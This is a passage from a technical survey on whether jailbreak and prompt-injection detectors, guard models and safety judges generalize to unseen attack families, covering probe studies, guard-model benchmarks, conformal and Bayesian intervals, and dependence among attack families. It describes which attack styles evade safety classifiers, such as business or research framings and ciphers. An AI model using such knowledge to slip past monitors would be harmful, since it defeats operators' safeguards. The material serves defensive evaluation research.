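The 57.0% estimates detection on new families, but calculating the family-level gap also requires MTK's detection rate on fresh prompts from families in its reference data. If that rate were 95%, the gap would be 38 percentage points. If it were 60%, the gap would be 3 points, and the main problem would be a weak detector rather than poor generalization.

Tehabsim and colleagues did measure both scores for one family, in an experiment close to the replacement in the exchange equality. They replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time they refitted the detector and reset the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The figures are averages over three reference sets:

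| Model | SAA detected, control | SAA detected, SAA in reference data | Other eleven, control | Other eleven, SAA in reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The gap for SAA was about 71 points on Llama-2, nearly 100 on Llama-3 and Vicuna, and slightly negative on Mistral. SAA was one of the families on which MTK performed worst, so the average gap over all twelve families could be much smaller.

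Adding SAA to the reference data lowered detection of the other eleven families on three of the four models. On Mistral, detection fell from 41.7% to 9.5%. When an extra family makes a detector worse at recognising new ones, a leave-one-out score based on K − 1 families overestimates the performance of the detector built from all K, which is the opposite of the usual bias.

### Conformal prediction

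Conformal prediction offers a guarantee for the next attack without assuming that detection rates follow a particular distribution. It ranks a new case among earlier calibration cases and relies on each position in the ranking being equally likely. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) extend the method to an observation from an unseen group. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that reordering the groups, or the observations within a group, changes no probabilities. This assumption is slightly weaker than independent draws from μ.

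A developer could use the method to choose a threshold at which the classifier flags an attack from a new family with probability at least 1 − α. The classifier must not have trained on any of the calibration families. Each of the K calibration families gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its prompts. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new family and counts as a miss at any finite threshold.

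For 12 families that weight is 7.7%, which exceeds the 5% of misses that a 95% guarantee allows, so the only threshold that qualifies is one that flags everything. The developer needs at least 19 families before any other threshold can qualify. A 90% guarantee is possible with 12, but the threshold has to catch at least 97.5% of attacks, averaged over the calibration families. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the standard method as conservative when there are few calibration groups.

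MTK would need a much lower threshold to reach 97.5%, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless prompts such a threshold flags. Like R₂, the guarantee is an average over families, so a classifier can satisfy a 90% guarantee and still completely miss one new family in ten.

Mallick and colleagues adapt the method to the case where a few observations from the new group are already available. The standard method can't use these observations, so the adapted one would suit an operator who has just collected the first examples of a new jailbreak. It uses some of the examples to adjust the score to the new group and the rest for calibration. It requires the size of a calibration group to be unrelated to the distribution of its members. Attack collections might violate this, for instance if the attacks that are hardest to detect are also the hardest to produce in large numbers.

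### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model makes stronger assumptions and gets more information from small samples. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework of this kind for evaluating AI systems. In a simple version for attack families, each family has its own detection rate, and the log-odds of these rates come from a common normal distribution. The model estimates the family rates together with the mean and spread of that distribution, and the analyst must supply priors for the mean and spread.

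Partial pooling moves the estimates for small families towards the overall mean. MTK caught 14 of the 19 GPT-3.5 paraphrases, or 73.7%, and pooling would lower that estimate to roughly 72%. The change is small because the families differ so much that the others provide little information about this one. Rates based on 500 prompts would barely change.

*HiBayES* argues that hierarchical models of this kind remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods become unreliable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with naive intervals and two kinds of resampling. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from resampling whole clusters. NIST finds that mixed models, a closely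 related approach, often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check.

But a better model can't make up for a shortage of families. If the log-odds of the 12 MTK detection rates come from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the next family's rate runs from about 2% to 99%, ignoring the small uncertainty in each rate. The model keeps the interval between 0 and 1 but leaves the operator almost as uncertain about the next jailbreak as before. With only 12 families, the estimated spread also depends noticeably on the prior, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors.

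## How large is the gap in published tests?

Few published tests measure the family-level gap directly, because that requires scoring a classifier properly on both known and new attack families. Reported losses range from almost nothing to 99 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the tests.

### Linear probes on 17 datasets

Fomin ran the most direct test, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Two of the datasets contain attacks on the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them. Of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text and six contain both. Fomin treated each dataset as a family. The classifier is a linear probe on the last-layer activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B.

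| Test | Prompts from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | Known datasets | 0.996 |
| Official test sets | Known datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave one dataset out | New datasets | 0.912 |

The first two rows measure performance on fresh prompts from known datasets. Fomin doesn't give the AUC on the training prompts, but it can't be above 1, so the prompt-level gap is at most 0.4 points. The family-level gap is 8.4 points, at least 20 times as large. This means a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack 0.4% of the time on known datasets and 8.8% of the time on new ones. More prompts from the same 17 datasets would barely reduce the family-level gap.

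The 8.4 points may be slightly off because of how Fomin calculated the last AUC. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the AUC pools all 17 sets of scores, so it compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If the probes use different scales, the pooled AUC can be low even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

Fomin repeated the test on three other language models. The gap was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B, although the two AUCs listed for the last model differ by 16.9. The cross-validation score was at least 0.996 every time, so it could not be used to predict which probe would do worst on new data. Success on one model also did not carry over to another. On InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions planted in the results of an AI agent's tool calls, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks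 without having trained on them, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

### Six gaps and their average

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one when it was known and when it was new:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy when known | Accuracy when left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
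| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Across the six datasets, the mean gap is 14.0 points and the standard deviation is 9.9. If the datasets are independent draws from one source, a 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 24.3 points for the mean gap, and from about −13 to 41 points for the gap on a new dataset. So the average gap is probably real, but six datasets are too few to tell whether it is small or very large.

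One of the six, the Enron emails, is a set of harmless messages rather than an attack family. Its gap therefore consists entirely of false alarms, which rise from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe hasn't trained on the emails. Without Enron, the mean gap is 13.4 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to 27.0, which just includes zero.

The two accuracy columns also use different prompts. Mosscap is a collection of attempts to extract a password. Its 99.5% score comes from 27,728 official test prompts, while its 79.4% score comes from a separate pool of 10,114. Deepset has only 116 test prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points is within sampling error. Some of the hardest datasets have no official test set. When Fomin left out HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the probe caught only 42.8% of it, but the comparison has no matching score for HarmBench as a known dataset.

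### What the probes learn

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% on the activations that the safety probe uses and 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would give an accuracy of about 14%. A safety probe can therefore easily use a prompt's source as a clue to its label.

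This doesn't prove that the probe relies on such clues. Fomin examined the 50 autoencoder features that most influenced the label and classed 14 as shortcuts, because their weights fell by at least half or changed sign when one dataset was missing. Deleting all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

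Another experiment removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the datasets. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of emails with planted instructions, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing the directions should have helped if a prompt's source and its harmfulness were separate signals. The two seem to overlap, so removing one damages the other.

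Fomin tried seven repairs, including this one. Adversarial training, which penalizes a network for internal features that reveal the dataset, gained 0.4 points of accuracy on left-out datasets, but the results for single datasets varied a lot between runs. Giving small datasets more weight lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and balancing the attack categories lost 0.8. Balancing the labels made almost no difference. Deleting 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B gained the most, at 0.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly found that no method clearly beat pooling all the data for images. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, so a better-tuned repair might do more.

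In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes, each on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts. Across seven language models, accuracy on new prompts from the same sets was between 98.8% and 100%. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of prompts from harmful sets not used in training.

Some probes did worse than chance. A Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 1.2% of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 10.2% of Dolly, a set of harmless ones. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas AdvBench and the harmless training set, Alpaca, consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would score almost perfectly on its own data and miss most of AdvBench.

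Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in several ways:

- They replaced the probes with naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short phrases. Most of these scored above 95% on known data, so the known data don't require any understanding of harm.
- They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts.
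- They then had GPT-4o reword these harmless prompts, and the probes labelled between 83% and 100% of them correctly.
- They tried harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The false-alarm rate was between 40% and 80%.

The probes had clearly learned phrasing and trigger words. But each had seen only one set of harmful prompts, which is the worst case for learning what attacks have in common. Fomin's probes trained on many more, and the two studies share a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and some test sets:

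| Probe | Datasets with attacks in training | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wei and colleagues, ForbiddenQuestions | 1 | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues, BeaverTailsEval | 1 | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Fomin, test dataset left out | 11 or 12 | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

The probes trained on more datasets caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, as the theory predicts for more families. The comparison somewhat overstates their performance, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and Fomin's probe could train on one while being tested on the other. When Fomin left both out of training, the detection rate across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

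### Guard models on newly written attacks

The probes in these studies are research tools, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten finished guard models, the kind that companies put in front of a chatbot. It compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

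The rows in the paper's list of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The extra 100 are harmless prompts, which add up to 610 in the rows but 510 in the total line. The published accuracies fit 510, so the error is probably in the list.

The mix of prompts causes a more serious problem. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches attacks as often as before. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, which allows a rough estimate of how many attacks it caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because Young does not say how each model did on the ten new harmless prompts.

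| Guard model | Published gap (points) | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B misses most attacks of both kinds, and the change in the mix explains nearly all of its 26-point drop and much of ShieldGemma's. Qwen3Guard and the larger Granite model do perform worse on the new attacks, with Qwen3Guard's detection rate falling by at least 53 points.

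This loss may not be a family-level gap. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the public score, but concedes that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to work. Some are hard to call attacks. One of the paper's examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a security trainee might ask for good reasons. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model with a more permissive policy could reasonably let this question through.

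Young's margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set assumes the 145 prompts are independent. But 47 are research requests and 28 are business requests, so the set contains only a few distinct styles. It also has only ten harmless prompts, too few to give a useful false-alarm rate. The results are strong evidence that Qwen3Guard misses certain framings, but they don't reliably show how much its performance would drop on new attacks in general.

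### Tests with little or no loss

Some detectors do very well on unseen attacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built AdvGuard to detect attempts to extract an operator's confidential instructions. They left out each of four attack families in turn. Recall on the missing family averaged 99.98% (99.9% for one family and 100% for the other three), with no false alarms.

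AdvGuard analyzes a whole series of queries instead of labelling a single prompt. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, and its final classifier receives only the strength and arrangement of these links. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request leaves a dense cluster, whatever words the request contains. All four families involve this repetition, so a classifier trained on three of them has already been trained on the main feature of the fourth. An attack that succeeds with one query would leave no such cluster, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape detection.

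The test was also easier than real use because it used equal numbers of attack and harmless graphs. In the main test, with one attack query for every nine harmless ones, recall ranged from 91% to 100% and the false alarm rate reached 3.4%. Four families is a very small sample. Even if a fifth were exchangeable with them, it would have about a one-in-five chance of being the hardest of the five, and the test sets no limit on how much harder it could be.

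Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoided training on attacks altogether. Their detector works on models that accept images as well as text:

1. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. It trains on safe requests and on plainly harmful ones, with no jailbreaks.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, trains on the lists of probabilities from safe requests only.
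3. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new list badly, the detector flags the request as an attack.

The AUC averaged between 0.97 and 0.98 across six jailbreak methods on each of three models, and the lowest single result was 0.88. Some of these attacks were hard for HiddenDetect, an earlier method that also doesn't train on jailbreaks. Its AUC ranged from 0.33 to 0.99 on one of the models.

The design has no known attack families, so it can't measure a gap between known and unseen families. A high AUC also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which matters a lot for a detector that flags anything unusual. Still, the result suggests that a detector may transfer better to unseen attacks if it learns what safe requests look like instead of memorising known attacks.

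*AttentionSwitch*, by Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes a defence built into the language model. It strengthens or weakens selected parts of the model so that the model refuses attacks. They trained it on three kinds of harmful prompt and tested it on nine, including six that were not in the training data. With 120 training prompts, four models rejected between 97% and 100% of the attacks, up from between 43% and 87% without the defence. These rates combine the known and new kinds, so they can hide weaker performance on the new ones.

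### Refusal detectors and safety judges

There is much less evidence on refusal detectors. No published study appears to train one on replies to some attack families and test it on replies to attacks from other families. Most checks are small and use ordinary replies from one or two sources.

The best reported score comes from *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity with a built-in refusal detector. The detector correctly classified 96.5% of 600 replies, compared with 76.7% when the model judged its own output. All the replies came from the same model, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle another model's way of refusing.

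Phrase lists are less reliable. They undercount refusals in some sets of replies and overcount them in others, so a researcher can't correct for the errors by assuming an undercount. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list identified only 36% of the refusals among 50 hand-labelled replies, but never flagged a compliant reply as a refusal. A guard model classified 86% of the same replies correctly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a different phrase list agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 replies and overcounted refusals.

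Safety judges, which decide whether a reply is harmful or an attack succeeded, have had more testing. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the replies in a dataset and found that the share of harmful replies a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. This is close to a test on a new family, because the harmful content stays the same and only its presentation is new.

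*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. It compared four judges with human labels on replies from four language models under several kinds of attack, and found accuracy close to chance. One judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on replies from Llama-3.1-8B. But people had labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and a second judge classifies half of those and all of the other 900 correctly. The second judge's accuracy is 50% on the flagged replies and 95% overall.

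The filter also makes it hard to attribute the judges' errors to the attacks. Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised harmful requests were among the hardest to judge, and one judge was right only 45% of the time. The results do show that a flag from one judge is poor evidence of a successful attack, since people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful. The paper mistakenly gives 22% as the harmless share.

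*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favourable results on two sets of human-labelled replies that had not been filtered this way. JADES, the best of six judges, matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The HarmBench judge matched them on 88.3% of the first set. These results pool all the attack methods, so a judge could still perform poorly on one of them.

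The second set contains no refusals, and only 73 of its 330 replies are successful attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced this set, reports that a HarmBench judge based on a general language model scored only 79.7%. Of the replies that judge counted as successes, only 53% were successful attacks.

### Why the results differ

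The size of the gap depends heavily on how families are chosen. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, the pooled AUC fell by another 2.8 points. Almost all of the loss on attacks came from direct harmful requests. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell by only one point, because the two jailbreak datasets had little in common. A family can also be too narrow to test a method well. In one of the twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues used, all the prompts repeat the same harmful request with different suffixes.

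The same loss can look larger or smaller depending on the metric. Fomin's Llama probe loses 8.4 points of AUC, an average of 14.0 points of accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets, and 20.1 points of detection on mosscap. Accuracy also depends on the share of harmless prompts, which is how LlamaGuard-3-8B could lose 26 points of accuracy while catching almost the same share of attacks. The studies would be easier to compare if they all reported detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

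Leakage can make the measured gap too large or too small. If a guard model trained on the public test prompts, its score on them is too high, which makes the gap too large. If the same text appears in a left-out dataset and in the training data, the score on the left-out dataset is too high, which makes the gap too small. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, and expects removing them to widen the gap.

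Harmless data can leak in a less obvious way, when a detector recognises the computer or website that a prompt came from. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) guards against this in a test of detectors for attacks on AI agents. It leaves each of seven attack families out of training in turn, along with the harmless sessions from the same machines. It also scores every detector when trained on all seven families, so the two results can be compared.

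Differences in difficulty are the hardest to rule out. Fomin reduces the problem by comparing each dataset with itself, but Young's new prompts have no score from a model trained on similar ones. A researcher could get that score by adding half of the new prompts to a guard model's training data and testing the model on the other half. If the model still missed most of them, the prompts would be hard or their labels doubtful. If it caught nearly all of them without raising more false alarms, unfamiliarity would explain most of the original loss.

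## Are attacks independent in the way the argument needs?

In the family-level proof, a coin flip decides whether each real family is swapped with its ghost. The joint distribution of all 2K families must stay the same whichever pairs are swapped. This holds if the pairs are independent of one another and both members of a pair have the same distribution.

Related families can violate these conditions. PAIR and TAP, two of the twelve families in the MTK test, both use an attacking model to refine prompts. Suppose one such method always leads to the other, so a sample contains both or neither. Swapping only TAP for its ghost could leave PAIR without TAP, which the source never produces, so the swap fails as it did for rewordings of a single template.

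### Attacks with a shared cause

The swap doesn't need full independence. All the families might depend on a shared cause, such as the generation of language models that attackers are trying to break. If the families are independent draws once that cause is fixed, and the ghosts are drawn under the same cause, swapping still changes no probabilities. The proof then remains valid, but R₂ becomes the error on new families from that generation only.

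Suppose only ciphers work in half of all generations and only role-play works in the other half. A classifier that catches every cipher and no role-play is tested on 12 families from a cipher generation. It makes no errors, and it will make none on the next family from that generation, but averaged over generations it misses half of all families. The test doesn't show this because the developer has sampled 12 families but only one generation.

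*Predictive PAC learnability* (Pestov, 2010) gives the extreme case, a sequence that repeats a single random draw forever. The sequence is exchangeable, because reordering identical values changes nothing, yet it contains no information about any other value. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by choosing a distribution at random and then drawing each value independently from it.

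Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, argue that a learner should aim for low error on the future of the sequence that produced the data, not low average error over other sequences that could have occurred. Under that aim, learning from exchangeable data takes no more examples than learning from independent data. That aim is reasonable for a filter that protects one generation of models, but an operator who expects to keep the filter when the models change needs data from several generations.

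### How real attacks are related

The most obvious dependence is between prompts built from the same parts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used 10,329 attack prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Let the error on a prompt vary with its strategy, its request and their particular combination, with variances V_s, V_r and V_c. If strategies and requests are independent draws, the variance of the mean error is

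V_s/33 + V_r/313 + V_c/10,329.

If the three variances are equal, the 10,329 prompts are equivalent to about 89 independent ones. Adding more requests would hardly help, because the first term depends only on the number of strategies. In *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, Nong and Ledent (2026) study a similar problem, in which training examples are groups of items from a finite pool. They define the sample size as the number of items, not the much larger number of groups.

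Attack families can also derive from one another or share a technique. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks collected from bug reports, expert testers and academic papers. Although the sources vary, 19 of the jailbreaks use ciphers, and some combine several strategies. A classifier that can't read ciphers could therefore fail on about two thirds of the collection for the same reason.

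Even unrelated attack methods may use the same harmful requests. Of the 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition data that HarmBench absorbed. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses all three collections, along with two others, as held-out test sources. Because the three share requests, good results on them partly count the same result more than once. Near-duplicates within a collection add to the problem, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) found far more of them in safety datasets than in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

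Exact text matching can't find most of these links because a request looks different inside each template. Published labels aren't enough to identify them either. In JailbreakDB, the large combined collection described in *SoK* (2025), a prompt's "source" may be a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method. A developer has to read the original papers to find out which families are related.

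### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Researchers mostly publish attacks that succeeded. In the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for poisoning attacks. Keeping only the successes would discard more than four in five attempts from every attack family. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) similarly limits its jailbreak training data to cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one.

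Filtering can preserve independence. If whether one family passes doesn't affect whether another does, the survivors are still independent draws, but from the distribution of families that work on the model used as the filter. That may even be the better distribution, because an operator cares most about attacks that work. But different attacks may work on the operator's model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this varies. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, from 25 sets of pretraining data and three random seeds for each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and they compared how often two models failed to refuse each prompt:

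| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Separate runs agree largely because some templates are strong and some requests are easy everywhere. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects from the 1,212 prompts where they could estimate them, the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs on the same data rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation between separate runs was then at most about 0.48.

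How much this matters depends on how strict the filter is. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. But the best of 91 templates stayed the best in only 27% of such pairs of models, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. The full set of attacks that worked on one model is therefore fairly representative of what works on similar models, but a list of only the most successful attacks partly reflects chance effects of one training run. All these models were small and had the same safety training, so commercial models may differ more.

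Publication can also make attack families differ more than independent draws would, if reviewers reject attacks that resemble earlier ones. The usual interval may then be too wide.

### New attacks made from old skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills used in earlier ones, such as presenting a request as academic research. According to the project page, an automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, and the resulting dictionary has about 397 basic skills.

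To test the idea, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later attacks. Reconstructing a later skill took about five to seven basic skills on average. As the dictionary covered more attacks, its score for explaining later skills rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They read this as a sign that attacks are becoming less novel.

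The later attacks cover only about three months, a short period for testing whether novelty is running out. A dictionary of broad skills might also explain many harmless prompts, so the attacks' score would be more informative alongside the score for harmless prompts. A classifier that recognizes every basic skill can still fail on an unfamiliar combination, and there are about 80 billion ways to choose five skills from 397.

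If the hypothesis is right, almost any two attack families have skills in common, so they aren't independent in the ordinary sense. But this overlap comes from a fixed stock of skills, and families could still be independent draws given that stock. The bound would then cover new attacks that combine skills from the stock, but not attacks that use a new basic skill.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Mistral-7B on 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 families. When they projected the activations onto two dimensions, families with very different wording overlapped substantially. For a probe that reads activations, such families may be more like one family than several.

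But two dimensions leave out a lot. Kang and colleagues needed 25 dimensions to retain 73% of the variation, and Fomin could usually identify a prompt's dataset from another model's full activations. Choosing 100 attack prompts for training to cover the 25 dimensions gave a modest benefit. The trained model refused 498 of 2,000 test attacks, compared with 461 after training on a random selection.

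Attacks developed on different models can also share a cause. Angell and colleagues tested their 10,329 prompts on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured two models' similarity by whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together. The more similar the models, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The 380 reported pairs count each pair in both directions and come from only 20 models, so they are far from 380 independent observations. But when one model was trained to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and attacks then transferred better between them, which supports the link.

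The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona attacks transfer between models far more often than ciphers. It suggests that persona attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. Two teams attacking different models may therefore find related persona attacks without reading each other's work. However, the study measured whether attacks break language models, and a separate safety classifier might miss different attacks.

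### Wider intervals and smaller gaps

If the attack families in a test are related to each other, the developer has fewer independent observations than families, so the usual interval is too narrow. If future families are related to those in the training data, the gap can be smaller than it would be for unrelated families, because the classifier has already been trained on similar attacks.

The example classifier misses 3% of fresh attacks from known families and 15% of attacks from unrelated new ones. If half of all future families are such close variants of known ones that it still misses only 3% of their attacks, and the other half are unrelated, its average miss rate on future families is 9%. The family-level gap is then 6 percentage points instead of 12.

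Fomin's test with AdvBench and HarmBench showed that a probe can catch far fewer attacks from a held-out collection when a closely related collection is also missing from its training data. The detection rate with the related collection in training is relevant to new collections that resemble an old one, and the rate without it is relevant to those that don't. A developer should report both, because nobody knows how often each case will arise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks select attacks without a shared scheme for stating or comparing their coverage.

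Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) make the same distinction for data that arrive in sequence in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*. They note that earlier theory assumed future examples were independent of the training sample, which is less realistic if the examples in the sample depend on one another. A bound on R₂ similarly applies to a new attack family drawn independently of the old ones. If the next family builds on earlier ones, the classifier's expected error on it may be lower, or it may be higher if attackers avoid what the classifier has learned to detect.

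### Merging and the design effect

The simplest repair is to merge related families and give each group a single random sign. In the MTK test, the three paraphrasing families have an average detection rate of 55.4%, and PAIR and TAP average 78.4%. Merging each group leaves nine units with a mean of 55.0% and a standard deviation of 32.5 points. The 95% interval for the mean widens from about ±0.20 to

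2.31 × 0.325/√9 = ±0.25.

Two of the remaining families, nanoGCG and SAA, add adversarial suffixes. Merging them as well would leave eight units and an interval of ±0.27.

Merging treats the families in a group as one observation, which may go too far. The detector caught most of the paraphrases written by the two GPT models, but only about a quarter of those written by Llama-2. The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, allows for partial dependence. Let ρ be the correlation between the error rates of two families in the same group, and let b be the size of a group. Families in different groups are independent. The variance of the plain mean is then

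(σ²/K) × D, where D = 1 + ρ × Σ b(b − 1)/K,

and the sum runs over the groups. D is the design effect, and K/D is the effective number of families. For the twelve families the sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. A standard estimate from their detection rates gives ρ of about 0.5, so D is 1.33 and the effective number is 9. That estimate is very rough, because only five families belong to a group with more than one member.

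With ρ = 1 the effective number is 7.2, lower than the nine units left after merging, because the plain mean still counts the paraphrasing attack three times out of twelve, while merging counts it once out of nine. In the collection of 28 jailbreaks, if the 19 ciphers had a correlation of 0.5 and the other nine were independent, the effective number would be only about 4. Merging the ciphers would leave ten units, but the mean would describe a future in which one attack in ten is a cipher. If two thirds of future attacks will be ciphers, the plain mean is the right quantity and its wide interval is correct.

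A cause shared by all K families is worse. If every pair has correlation ρ, the effective number is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, twelve families are worth 5.7, and no number of families is worth more than 10. As with the correlation in cross-validation, the developer can't detect this one from a single generation of attacks.

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species, since related species inherit traits from common ancestors. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) warns that counting species instead of independent evolutionary changes can exaggerate statistical significance. *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018) defines the effective number as 1 + p(n − 1), where p runs from 0 for identical species to 1 for independent ones. A biologist can calculate p from the evolutionary tree and a model of how traits change, but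 for attack families, someone would first have to reconstruct the tree.

### Dependency graphs

Merging works badly when relationships overlap. Suppose each new attack combines one new skill with the skill introduced by the attack before it. Neighbouring attacks then share a skill, so merging related attacks would join the whole chain into one unit, even though the first and third attacks have no skill in common.

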